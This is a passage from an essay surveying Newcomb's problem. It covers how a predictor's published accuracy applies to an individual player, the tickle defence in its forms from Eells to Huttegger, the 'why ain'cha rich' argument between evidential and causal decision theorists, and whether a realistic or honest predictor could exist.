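If she takes both boxes, the probability that she is in the smaller group falls to 0.09/0.85, or 11%, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.230 that the box is full. Her own-case accuracy is therefore 0.770 after either choice, which equals R. One-boxing is worth about $770,000 to her and two-boxing about $231,000. Her choice is evidence about her group, which determined the odds of the forecast. Neal proves that own-case accuracy equals R for any group sizes, one-boxing rates and forecast probabilities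 that give accuracy R, so a player who knows neither her group nor those numbers should also use R.

FDT's recommendation against such a predictor is less clear. The predictor does not model the player's reasoning, which suggests that FDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal considers whether the earlier players, whose choices the predictor counted, used something like her decision procedure, so that she should imagine their choices changing along with hers. He finds this idea extravagant but leaves the question open.

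Most real players would be somewhere in between. They know which group they belong to, and perhaps how large it is, but not how its members choose. Such a player's own choice is then a sample of one from her group. If she takes one box, she should think one-boxing somewhat more common there, and a one-boxing forecast more likely. Neal works this out for a predictor with R = 0.7 and two groups. The player begins by treating every one-boxing rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely in each group, discards the combinations for which an accuracy of 0.7 is impossible, and updates on her own choice. Her own-case accuracy is the same whether she takes one box or two:

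| Sizes of the two groups | Player in the larger group | Player in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.727 | 0.660 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.717 | 0.631 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.704 | 0.620 |

A predictor that is right 70% of the time overall can do badly with a small group of people, but not with a large one. Members of the larger group should therefore expect it to be right about them more than 70% of the time, and members of the smaller group less often.

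With equal groups, the answer is exactly R because nothing distinguishes one group from the other. In Neal's proof, if the player's prior treats the groups alike, her own-case accuracy must be the same whichever group she is in. Its average over the groups is R, so it is R in each. The proof requires only that her prior stay the same when the groups' labels rotate, with the second group taking the place of the first, the third that of the second, and so on. Her prior can also meet this condition if she knows that the groups make up 60% and 40% of the population but not which is which. Belonging to a group is then evidence that it is the larger one, so her own-case accuracy is 0.6 × 0.727 + 0.4 × 0.660, which is again 0.700. The prior also treats one-boxing and two-boxing alike, so the table needs only one figure for both choices.

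None of these shifts comes close to changing EDT's recommendation. A player with an own-case accuracy of 0.631 values one box at $631,000 and both at $370,000. In Neal's most lopsided example, a player in the smaller group has strong and unequal expectations about how the two groups choose. Her own-case accuracy is 0.769 if she takes one box and only 0.287 if she takes both, so the situation is no longer a proper Newcomb problem by his criteria. But the box is full with probability 0.769 if she one-boxes and 0.713 if she two-boxes. That gap of 0.056 is the smallest in any of his tables for partly informed players, and it is 56 times what EDT requires. A player can easily have good reason to reject the published accuracy as a figure for herself, but EDT's verdict reverses only if she already knows almost everything she could learn about the forecast from her choice.

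### What only you know

Players also know things about themselves no predictor working from groups could find out. Neal models this with a second set of categories that only the player can see, such as having developed a headache while deliberating. Again let R be 0.7, and suppose the predictor uses two equal groups. If a private trait divides people 80 to 20, those in the majority should expect an accuracy of about 0.735 and those in the minority about 0.562. A player who doesn't know how common her trait is, and has no reason to think it is associated with either choice, should still expect 0.7.

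Real people have far more than one private trait, and Neal regards this as the biggest threat to a realistic Newcomb problem. You may have had a strange religious upbringing that you think still affects your reasoning, or have just thought of a clever new argument for taking both boxes that you doubt anyone could have foreseen. The predictor can reduce such doubts by keeping its groups secret, or by making them so narrow that seemingly unusual traits are common within them.

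A very accurate predictor leaves less room for exceptions. Suppose people like you make up a share u of all one-boxers. Even if every wrong forecast about a one-boxer were about one of your kind, the predictor would still be right about at least

1 − (1 − R1)/u

of them. With R1 = 0.9 and u = 0.1 this is zero, so the record is compatible with complete failure on people like you. With R1 = 0.9999 it is 0.999. The bound is useless, though, to someone who describes herself in such detail that she is the only one of her kind, and anybody can do that. She needs some view about which of her traits matter to the choice, and a record of forecasts and outcomes doesn't supply one.

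Whether a record applies to you also depends on what the earlier players knew. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a forum post, discusses a variant called Newcomb's Soda, in which a drink influences which ice cream people choose. The post's recommendation depends on whether the earlier subjects knew, as you do, that the soda and the ice cream were connected. If they didn't, they chose by taste alone, and their choices may be poor evidence about yours because you are also considering the correlation.

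### The tickle defence

Introspection could raise or lower the predictor's accuracy, and it could also make your act uninformative about the prediction. In the smoking lesion case, someone who notices her desire to smoke, the "tickle", already has the bad news about her health. Smoking tells her nothing more, so EDT permits her to smoke. In symbols, if T is what introspection reveals, S the state of the world and A the act, then P(S | A & T) = P(S | T). *Newcomb's Problem* states the general result: when you know enough about yourself that your act brings no new information about the prediction, EDT and CDT agree.

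Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that rational people always have a tickle of this kind. The match between forecasts and choices must have an explanation, presumably a common cause that the predictor can detect. According to Eells, such a cause can affect a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. She can know what those are, and once she does, her choice is no longer evidence about the forecast. A follower of EDT should therefore take both boxes.

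One weak point is the claim that the cause must work through beliefs and desires. Neal suggests that the cause might instead affect which decision rule a person follows. Eells ruled this out, arguing that rational people all use the correct rule, but careful people have argued about Newcomb's problem for decades without agreeing on which rule is correct. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects Neal's suggestion in the smoking case because a lesion that worked through decision rules would have no effect on people who had never heard of the correlation. Those people would make the same choice under EDT and CDT. Neal answers that everyone in the story could know about the correlation.

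Ahmed himself makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Alice thinks that she and her partner share a way of deliberating that is partly a matter of chance. Even if she knows all her beliefs and desires at the outset, and every passing inclination along the way, she can find out what she will choose only by deciding. Until then, each option remains evidence about what her partner will do. The same goes for a predictor that has somehow captured how she deliberates, because its forecast depends on the outcome of her deliberation, which introspection can't show her in advance.

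EDT's verdict depends on how the predictor works, even when the record stays the same. Suppose that two predictors are each right about 90% of one-boxers and of two-boxers. One measures the inclination that people feel on first hearing the problem, and the other models their reasoning to the end. Under EDT, someone who is aware of her first inclination should take both boxes against the first predictor and one box against the second. Ahmed supposes that the participants in the experiment with the fictitious MIT program thought it had detected their initial inclinations, in which case EDT would have recommended taking both boxes. Neal agrees that EDT would have recommended this if they had believed it, but sees little reason to think that they did.

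### Can deliberation use up the evidence?

Eells assumes that by the end of deliberation a rational agent has learned everything about herself that bears on the forecast. Brian Skyrms tested this in 1982 by modelling deliberation as a process in time. At each moment the agent has some probability of ending up with both boxes, which rises while two-boxing has the higher expected utility under EDT and falls while one-boxing does. If *a* and *b* stay fixed, she moves steadily towards one-boxing. To represent Eells's assumption, Skyrms let the gap between *a* and *b* shrink to zero as she becomes certain of either choice.

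The agent then gets stuck. While she is undecided, the gap is large, so she moves towards one-boxing. As she becomes surer of one-boxing, the gap shrinks, and when it reaches K/M the two acts look equally good. If she became any surer, two-boxing would look better and she would move back towards it. She ends up almost sure of taking one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent who starts out nearly certain of two-boxing becomes fully certain of it.

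Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, changes one assumption. In his model the gap shrinks because the agent is learning about herself, however sure she is of her choice. It keeps shrinking as long as any correlation remains, and once closed it stays closed. Huttegger's agent therefore keeps deliberating at the point where Skyrms's stops. When the gap drops below K/M, two-boxing becomes the better act by EDT's own standard, and she begins to favour it. She may lean towards one-boxing for much of her deliberation, but from every undecided starting point she ends up certain of taking both boxes.

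*Metatickles and Ratificationism* argues against Eells that removing the correlation doesn't always lead a deliberator to the right act. The objection concerns problems in which neither act is better in every state of the world. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better in both states, so the objection doesn't affect Huttegger's result there.

Huttegger's assumption that the gap keeps closing is more vulnerable. Suppose introspection reduces it from 0.98 to 0.01. The agent has learned nearly everything about herself, yet one-boxing is still worth $9,000 more to her than two-boxing. She switches to two-boxing only if introspection removes practically the whole correlation. Huttegger agrees that it won't if she believes the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can discover by thinking. He says such an agent lacks integrity, meaning that something other than her beliefs,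 her desires and the decision rule she endorses influences her choice.

David Lewis had already conceded that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also advise partly rational agents, whose choices may depend on things they can't see in themselves. Huttegger replies that we should compare two theories by taking the best version of each, followed by someone able to apply it. That is a fair way to compare theories, but an agent facing the boxes wants to know whether she is such a person. Human beings often can't say why they chose as they did, so Lewis's partly rational agent may well be the normal case.

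### The one-boxer who knows herself

The argument in Pruss's *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing* (2025) requires much less self-knowledge than Eells's did. Suppose you know that you have a one-boxer's character, and the predictor is accurate but fallible. You can infer that it predicted one-boxing, so there is money in both boxes and you should take both. You will probably expect to take only one, but Pruss sees nothing strange in predicting that you won't do the rational thing, since weakness of will is common. If you know instead that you have a two-boxer's character, you can infer that the opaque box is empty, and you should again take both. On this view, one-boxing principles are unstable in a way that two-boxing principles are not, because it is irrational to act on one-boxing principles once you find out that you are firmly committed to them.

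A familiar objection to two-boxing is that someone who has two-boxing principles and expects to face Newcomb's problem will wish she had one-boxing principles instead. Pruss gives this objection little weight, because people would also have reason to regret holding a correct principle if a madman tortured everyone who held it.

The argument moves quickly from knowing your character to knowing the forecast. Take 10,000 people with a one-boxer's character, of whom 9,900 take one box and 100 switch to both at the last moment. If the predictor goes only by character, it fills all 10,000 boxes. The switchers each get $1,001,000, and switching is right under EDT, as Pruss says. Suppose instead that the predictor also foresees ten of the 100 switches and leaves those ten boxes empty. Someone who knows she has this character is 99.9% sure, before choosing, that her box is full. But one-boxing is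 worth $1,000,000 to her and switching is worth $901,000 on average, so under EDT she should stay with one box. Switching pays more on average only if the predictor foresees fewer than one switch in a thousand, and you can't tell whether that is so just from knowing that you are a one-boxer, or even from being nearly certain that the box is full.

Followers of UDT can reject the argument sooner. They treat what they have learned about their own character like any other observation, and keep to the policy that looked best before they learned it.

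### How much better does the predictor know you?

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, gives a formula for the comparison these arguments depend on. He separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions, so the agent can be uncertain about what she will choose. Let p be her probability that she will take one box. The predictor calculates its own probability ω from its data, then fills the box with probability ω. She doesn't know ω, and under her beliefs it has variance σ². Hoang assumes that she and the predictor started from the same prior, and that the predictor has all her data and possibly more.

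If she learned ω she would adopt it as her own probability, since it rests on everything she knows and perhaps more besides. It follows that p is the average of ω. Once ω is given, her choice and the filling of the box are independent events, each with probability ω. The probability that she takes one box and finds it full is therefore the average of ω², which equals p² + σ². Dividing by p gives the probability of a full box if she takes one, and a similar step gives the probability if she takes both:

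a = p + σ²/p

b = p − σ²/(1 − p)

The gap between them is σ²/(p(1 − p)), so EDT favours one box when

σ²/(p(1 − p)) > K/M

p(1 − p) measures her uncertainty about her own choice. The left-hand side is the fraction of that uncertainty she expects the predictor's extra data to remove. If she thinks the predictor has no extra data, the fraction is zero and she should take both boxes. If she thinks it knows nearly everything about her, the fraction is close to one and she should take one box. Hoang also proves that giving the predictor more data can never reduce the fraction.

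With the standard prizes, the predictor needs only a tiny advantage. An agent who gives herself even odds of one-boxing should take one box if σ is above 0.016. Roughly, it is enough if the predictor would put her chances at 48% or 52% when she puts them at 50%.

The two-group example fits the formula if the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the one-boxing rate in the player's group. For a player who doesn't know her group, p is 0.15 and ω is either 0.05 or 0.55, so σ² is 0.04. The gap is 0.04/0.1275, or about 0.31, and she should take one box. If she learns her group, she also learns ω, so the variance drops to zero and she should take both boxes. A complete tickle would have the same effect. Huttegger's exception is a predictor for which σ² stays above zero however long she deliberates.

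Hoang gives examples, more ordinary than Omega, of how someone else could forecast your choice better than you can just before you make it. A teacher who has put Newcomb's problem to generations of students may be good at guessing what the next student will do, and large institutions pay outside auditors to find out how their own decisions are made.

The theorem doesn't cover the most realistic case, in which you and the predictor each know things that the other doesn't. Hoang expects the same tendency there but doesn't prove it. An agent who could play many times could measure the predictor's advantage. She would write down her probability of taking one box before each round, then check whether the forecasts still matched her choices across rounds with the same probability. Leslie's chooser, whose last-moment choices the predictor foresaw every time, has evidence of this kind about himself.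 Someone who plays once has to rely on evidence about other people, and she would need to know how well they could have predicted themselves as well as what they chose and what the predictor forecast.

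## Do the winnings of past one-boxers show that one-boxing is rational?

A record of past players may also list each player's winnings. In Newcomb's problem, each of the four possible amounts appears only once in the payoff table, so the winnings give you the same information about the predictor as the choices and forecasts. Someone who left with $1,001,000 must have taken both boxes after a forecast of one-boxing. Many people still find the winnings a persuasive reason to one-box. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky describes a predictor that has been right on all 100 observed occasions, so every one-boxer left with a million dollars and every two-boxer with a thousand. The argument from winnings is named after the question one-boxers use to taunt two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

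### The argument from average returns

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call this the best-known argument for EDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their version in steps:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better.
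4. CDT is therefore committed to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price add that if everyone knows which strategy will do better on average, it is rational to follow that strategy. Two-boxers accept that one-boxers do better on average, and they can't blame their smaller winnings on bad luck, since they expected the opaque box to be empty.

Causal decision theorists reject the step from average returns to rationality. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that the expected return on an act is just its expected utility under EDT, so assuming that a rational person maximises it means assuming EDT. He therefore restates the argument as an inference from the fact that one-boxers are richer to the best explanation of that fact, which is that they chose rationally.

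### Were one-boxers offered better boxes?

Gibbard and Harper (1978) explain one-boxers' winnings differently. They argue that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards the irrational choice, irrational people will be rich. Lewis agrees in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) and says that two-boxers never could choose to have a million, because there was no million in front of them.

A worked example shows how this reply treats the record. Suppose, as Wells does, that the predictor scans each player's brain for a property E and forecasts one-boxing for everyone who has it. Let 2,000 people play:

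| | Has E, box full | Lacks E, box empty | Average over both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $0 each | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people, $1,001,000 each | 990 people, $1,000 each | $11,000 |

Among players whose opaque box was full, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among players whose box was empty. When you pool the two groups, one-boxers win far more on average, because most of them had full boxes. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Causal decision theorists compare players within a group, since nobody can change groups by choosing differently. On their view, every one-boxer could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

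Wells supports this with a case in which the predictor fills the box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box, one-boxers will again be richer on average, but they are plainly wasting $1,000. An evidentialist can agree, because players know their own eye colour. Their choice therefore gives them no evidence about what is in the box, and EDT recommends taking both. But in the brain-scan example, nobody knows whether she has E. An evidentialist will say that the pooled average is the right one for her, because it covers everyone who knew as little as she does. So the two sides can agree on every number in the table but disagree about which comparison to use.

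Yudkowsky also objects that the predictor doesn't favour irrational people, because it rewards people for the choice it foresees, however they arrive at it. He proposes that a rational agent should never envy someone else merely for their choice. He is answering James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, who imagines a two-boxer called Rachel and a one-boxer called Irene. Rachel admits that she would like to be Irene's type, because that type gets a full box, but she still thinks that taking the thousand is right for either type. If she had copied Irene's choice in front of her own empty box, she would have left with nothing. Her reasoning answers Yudkowsky only if you hold the contents of the box fixed when asking what would have happened if she had one-boxed, and one-boxers dispute that you should.

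In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019), Ahmed attacks the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. In a Frankfurt case, someone makes a choice unaided, but a hidden device would have forced the same choice on her if she had been about to choose otherwise. Advocates of these cases say that she had no opportunity to do anything else. According to Ahmed, anyone who accepts that description can't also say that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. A two-boxer could reject that description of Frankfurt cases.

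Lewis hoped to show that even one-boxers must accept Gibbard and Harper's point, because a predictor could just as well reward whatever EDT calls irrational. He found that no such predictor is possible. As in the last section, let *a* be the probability that the box is full if you take one box, and *b* the probability if you take both. If EDT recommended two boxes, this predictor would reward one-boxing, which would put *a* near 1 and *b* near 0, so EDT would recommend one box. If EDT recommended one box, the predictor would reward two-boxing, so EDT would recommend two. If the choices tied, the predictor would never leave a million, and the extra $1,000 would break the tie. A follower of CDT can therefore expect, when she chooses, that the choice she considers irrational will be the richly rewarded one, but a follower of EDT can't. Lewis concluded, with regret, that the argument ends in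 a standoff.

In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer answers the taunt by distinguishing having wealth from creating it. She decides that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people's choices create over the long run. By this measure, the two-boxers in the table each created $1,000, while the one-boxers didn't create their millions, which were there before they chose.

### A game in which followers of EDT end up poorer

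Wells thinks winnings are good evidence of rationality when everyone has had the same opportunities, and he designed a game to meet that condition. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying doesn't affect what is inside.

After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether you will pay for the box, and then sets a light. It turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and it expects you to take the box for free. It turns the light off if the box holds the invoice and it expects you to pay. In the other two cases it tosses another coin. You will see the light before you decide about the box, unless you pay a fee of $2,000 not to see it. With a predictor that is never wrong, EDT values the options as follows, before subtracting any fee:

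| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Light not seen | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

If the light is on and you pay, the box must hold the cheque, because the predictor would have turned the light off for an invoice. If you take the box for free, there is still a one-in-three chance of an invoice. The reasoning is similar when the light is off. A follower of EDT would therefore pay for the box whatever she saw, but before she looks she regards that as a $3,000 mistake. She prefers to pay the $2,000 fee and then take the box for free, which loses her $1,000 a game on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000. Wells gets the same verdicts with a 99% accurate predictor.

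Evidentialists might reply that they lose money because they can't commit themselves in advance. Wells answers that followers of CDT can't either, and they don't lose money. A follower of UDT also gains $1,000, because the contents depend only on a fair coin and the best policy is never to pay.

Ahmed's reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which his claim is true. It derives four possible problems from the example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well in each. It also offers a case in which followers of CDT end up worse off with the same opportunities. Weatherson reports the main complaint about Wells's example, which is that the two players aren't in the same situation at the first stage because they expect to do different things later. He replies that this complaint would also disqualify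 the original argument, because in Newcomb's problem the one-boxer thinks the box is full and the two-boxer thinks it is empty. An evidentialist could answer that two players who are still undecided need not differ in this way. But followers of each theory who know themselves well will differ, and the original argument compares the winnings of those people.

### From the smoking lesion to one forecast for everyone

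The causal reply is most convincing in the smoking lesion case, where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. In the usual version, Susan would enjoy smoking, and almost everyone agrees she should smoke. Neal imagines a non-smoker asking a dying smoker, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The smoker can answer that she has the lesion through no fault of her own, and the non-smoker gave up a pleasure for nothing.

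Neal starts from this case to argue for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Evidentialists usually explain the agreement about Susan by the tickle defence. To remove the tickle, Neal returns to the possibility that the lesion makes people more likely to follow a decision rule such as CDT. In this version, everyone has the same beliefs and desire to smoke, and a trial that forced randomly chosen people to smoke found no effect on cancer. He thinks you should still smoke, but he is less sure that the non-smokers could have done better, because they lack the lesion that promotes what he regards as clear reasoning.

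He then considers an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for everyone. It estimates q, the share of the population that takes one box. It fills every player's opaque box if q is above one half and fills none if q is below one half. You know that q is either R or 1 − R, for some R above one half, but you don't know which.

Suppose you give each possibility a probability of one half and consider yourself typical, so that your probability of taking one box is R if q = R and 1 − R if q = 1 − R. By Bayes' rule,

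P(q = R | you take one box) = ½R / (½R + ½(1 − R)) = R

The same calculation gives P(q = 1 − R | you take both boxes) = R. Your choice is therefore evidence of strength R about the box, as in the standard problem, and EDT recommends one box whenever R is above 0.5005, even though the predictor has no skill at telling one player from another. It is right about all the one-boxers and wrong about all the two-boxers, or the reverse.

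With R = 0.8 and 1,000 players, the winnings are:

| | If q = 0.8, box full | If q = 0.2, box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 800 people, $1,000,000 each | 200 people, $0 each |
| Two-boxers | 200 people, $1,001,000 each | 800 people, $1,000 each |

In every possible population, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Neal concludes that the objection "Why aren't you rich?" doesn't apply to these two-boxers. They expect to be poor only because they treat their own choice as evidence of what the majority does.

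An evidentialist can object here, because the table has the same structure as the one for brain property E. If you pool the two columns, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, which are the values EDT assigns to the two acts. Unlike in the brain-property case, only one of the populations exists, so nobody will ever see the pooled record. The evidentialist therefore can't point to a large group of rich one-boxers, but her probabilities don't change.

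Very little evidence can end the conflict in the impersonal problem. Suppose you watch other members of the population choose before you do. When R is 0.8, each one-boxer you see multiplies the odds that q = 0.8 by four, and each two-boxer divides them by four. Once one choice is six ahead of the other, which takes only six people if they all choose alike, your choice can shift the probability of a full box by only about 0.0009. This is less than K/M, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. In the standard problem, watching other people choose doesn't have this effect unless you also learn from it what the predictor forecast for you.

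Neal extends this argument to a standard problem, in which the predictor sorts people into categories, by asking what connects your choice with the forecast. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading, relatives and much else. Any of these differences might influence both your choice and the earlier choices that the predictor studied. Neal argues that you would take both boxes if you knew all the connections, whatever those connections were, so you should also take both without knowing them. He suspects that people resist this conclusion because there are too many possible connections to picture each one, whereas the smoking lesion problem has only two possibilities.

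This relies on the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would prefer one act whatever the state, you should prefer it when you don't know the state. Evidentialists accept the principle only where the choice is no evidence about the state. They agree that someone who knew all the connections should take both boxes, but their reason is that her choice would no longer give her any evidence about the state. They can also reject Neal's earlier step and say that you shouldn't smoke if the lesion affects decision rules. Neal asks how they would then explain away the intuition that Susan should smoke. The tickle defence gives them an explanation, so the strength of his argument depends on whether you share his judgement about the lesion without a tickle. That case is unfamiliar enough for reasonable people to disagree.

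### Paying to learn the common cause

John Pollock proposed a case in which the predictor relies on a gene with two variants, one common among one-boxers and the other among two-boxers. Before choosing, you can take a test that reveals your variant, and so tells you whether the box is full. According to Neal, Pollock considers it uncontroversial that you should take both boxes whatever the result. He concludes that you should also take both without the test, and that paying $500 for it would be pointless. Neal agrees, provided that the test is offered only rarely, by luck, and after the prediction, since otherwise the tests would distort the record. He thinks EDT implies that someone in the smoking lesion case should pay for a test and then smoke whatever the result. He calls this clearly irrational, and finds the same reasoning persuasive for the gene test.

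Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem. Before the test, your choice is a symptom of what is in the box, but afterwards it isn't, so different acts can be rational at the two times. Assuming that this change doesn't matter amounts to assuming that EDT is false.

But would EDT recommend the test? Let *t* be the probability that the box is full given that you buy it. You will then take both boxes, so buying is worth *t*M + K − $500. Taking one box untested is worth *a*M. With the standard prizes, buying is better only if

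*t* > *a* − 0.0005

Suppose *a* is 0.99, half the population has each variant, and buying the test is no evidence of which one you have. Then *t* is 0.5, buying is worth $500,500, and one-boxing is worth $990,000, so EDT recommends taking one box and refusing the test. Neal's criticism applies only if buying the test is almost as good a sign of the one-box variant as one-boxing is. That could happen if the gene works by making people follow EDT and only followers of EDT buy the test.

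The first case is arguably more embarrassing for EDT. A follower of EDT expects to win $501,000 if she takes the free test and $489,000 more if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $489,000 to avoid it. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence is always worth having before a decision, but his proof relies on assumptions that EDT violates in cases like this. The test is worth nothing to a follower of CDT, because she takes both boxes with or without it. Ahmed's reply explains why EDT's advice changes after the test, but an evidentialist still has to accept paying a large sum to avoid free evidence.

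### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, suggests treating the dispute as a question about experimental design. If the experimenter varies the act and holds everything else fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If the experimenter instead varies the decision theory people follow, before the predictor examines them, those whose theory recommends one-boxing earn far more. Greene favours judging theories by the second experiment, since it would be odd for rationality to be a handicap. Greene also rejects the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality, because it rewards anyone it predicts will one-box, whatever theory leads them to do so.

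This doesn't vindicate EDT, because its success doesn't generalise. In a world of transparent Newcomb problems, followers of EDT take both boxes and tend to end up as poor as followers of CDT. Greene wants a theory that recommends taking one box in both versions and also permits Susan to smoke, since neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion. None of the theories of this kind that Greene examines is entirely satisfactory, and Greene suspects that no theory does best in every problem.

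Past players chose their own theories, so the record of their winnings isn't a randomized experiment. If a coin toss had assigned the theories before the predictor examined the players, the result would have depended on how the predictor worked. A predictor that went by a gene would have filled the box equally often for both groups, so the people assigned to one-boxing would have left with $1,000 less on average than those assigned to two-boxing. With a predictor that modeled people's reasoning and was 99% accurate, they would have left with about $979,000 more. Yet both predictors could have produced the same record among players who chose for themselves. The record can show how often each choice went with a full box, but not whether adopting a one-boxing theory would have filled yours.

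Even a proper experiment would rank theories only for the problems it included. Weatherson describes a game in which a player sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses Up or Down. A demon that has predicted her strategy then tries to guess the result. After heads, every theory recommends Up. After tails, EDT recommends Down, while one recent version of CDT recommends Up. The follower of EDT reveals the result by choosing Up after heads and Down after tails, and she averages 42 points. The follower of the causal theory always chooses Up, which doesn't reveal the result, and she averages 127. Most of her advantage comes from a prize of 400 points that she sometimes wins after heads. If that prize were below 60 points, the follower of EDT would do better. Yet the size of the prize doesn't affect what either theory recommends after tails, which is the only case where they disagree.

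Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently cite one-boxers' greater winnings in support of their theory. Average winnings show which theory would have been best to adopt at the start, whereas EDT and CDT both evaluate acts from the moment of choice. His objection doesn't apply to theories such as UDT, which evaluate policies from that earlier standpoint. A follower of UDT can use a record of payoffs to compare policies, but only if the record comes from the mix of problems she expected to face and the predictor would have treated her as it treated the people in the record.

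## What if the predictor is cheating or lying?

So far we have assumed that the predictor makes a forecast, fills the box by the announced rule and then leaves the box alone. An agent who has only a record of successes can't assume this, because the record could have been produced without forecasting. A conjuror who removes the million whenever someone reaches for both boxes would have a flawless record. So would an organiser who hired all the earlier players and never had a million. The agent should take one box from the conjuror and both from the organiser, so it needs to know how the successes were produced as well as how frequent they were.

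### Mackie's list of explanations

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, went through the possible explanations one by one. He called the predictor the seer, cut the large prize to $10,000 and supposed that the seer had been right about everyone so far. Most of his explanations settle the choice at once:

| How the seer succeeds | What you should do |
|---|---|
| A hidden trapdoor empties the box if you take both | Take one box |
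| Your choice causes the earlier forecast | Take one box |
| The seer learns from your choices in earlier rounds | Take one box, for the sake of later rounds |
| The seer hypnotises you into making the choice it has prepared for | Take both if you can, but you aren't free to |
| The seer reads a character that fixes your choice | Advice is useless |
| The seer reads a character that you can still shape beforehand | Become a one-boxer |
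| The seer has been lucky, or uses a method that sometimes fails | Take both boxes |

Mackie thought that if players can fool the seer, the best character would be a deceptive one. You would first intend to take only the closed box, then change your mind at the last minute. In a repeated game, you would have to seem reformed each time and then give in to temptation again.

He concluded that the situation "simply cannot occur", because no conceivable explanation fits everything that readers naturally take the story to specify. The trapdoor and backward causation both let your choice affect the box. If your character fixes your choice, you have nothing to decide. If the predictor has just been lucky, you have no reason to expect a correct forecast about yourself.

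This argument is strong against a seer that never fails, but weaker against a psychologist who is right 90% of the time. Neal notes that Mackie called the question of what to do "idle" if your character determines the choice, but softened this for cases where character and choice are less tightly connected. EDT recommends taking one box at any accuracy above 0.5005, so it conflicts with CDT even without a seer.

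### Could an honest predictor exist?

José Luis Bermúdez wasn't convinced that Mackie had covered every possibility, but he saw little point in inventing ever stranger predictors. In 2018 he looked instead at proposed real-life cases. Gallow gives two such examples in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*. A Calvinist who resists temptation gets evidence that she is predestined for heaven, although nothing she does can change that. A voter who goes to the polls gets evidence that people like her are going too.

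Bermúdez reserves the name "Newcomb problem" for cases where EDT and CDT disagree, and he denies that any realistic case qualifies. As Gallow explains, Bermúdez thinks a realistic agent can obtain all the readily available information about the forecast before she decides. Her act then gives her no new evidence about the forecast, and both theories recommend taking two boxes. This argument resembles the tickle defence and has the same weakness, because the predictor may have information she can't readily obtain.

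He ended with a challenge to describe a case in full, including a convincing explanation of how a rational agent could have the conditional probabilities that the problem requires. Neal answers with his predictor that sorts people into groups. This is a good answer because it relies only on statistical patterns that very probably exist, and a player who doesn't know her group can work out why the published accuracy applies to her. But the predictor gets its data from staged games, so a player who understands the method has to consider that her own game may be staged.

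The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* describes a different set-up, in which an organiser uses your own earlier choice as the forecast. If some treatment could temporarily stop you from forming memories, you could play on two successive days, and your first choice would determine what was in the box the second time. The organiser wouldn't actually have to do this, as long as you were reasonably confident that he had. The other players you watched could be paid actors. According to the post, many people would probably give his story more than 80% credence in suitable circumstances. Bermúdez asked how someone could come to have particular probabilities, and one way is to be successfully deceived. The experiment with the fictitious MIT program already worked this way.

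Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, thinks the search for a realistic mechanism misses the point. He builds on a late remark by the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, who compared Newcomb problems to Escher's staircase, which climbs forever and returns to where it began. On this view, the link between choice and forecast is impossible by design, and anyone who retells the story to make it possible has changed the problem. Slezak himself traces the puzzle to hidden self-reference. The player tries to choose the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts, but the predictor forecasts whatever she chooses, so she is trying to choose the opposite of what she chooses, much as the liar sentence asserts its own falsehood. He concludes that there is no right choice and that the debate between EDT and CDT is misconceived.

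The formula fits someone trying to outwit a perfect predictor, but not a follower of CDT, who takes both boxes whatever the forecast was and expects the opaque one to be empty. It also requires the forecast to match the choice every time, whereas Slezak's own predictor is right only 95% of the time, so a player's choice can differ from the forecast without contradiction.

Slezak also proposes a laboratory version. Scalp electrodes can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding, which leaves a computer just enough time to fill the box. Neal calls this ridiculous, because the problem requires ample time to think after the predictor has finished. If the predictor waits until you have almost decided, your deliberation can influence the contents, and CDT no longer clearly recommends taking both boxes.

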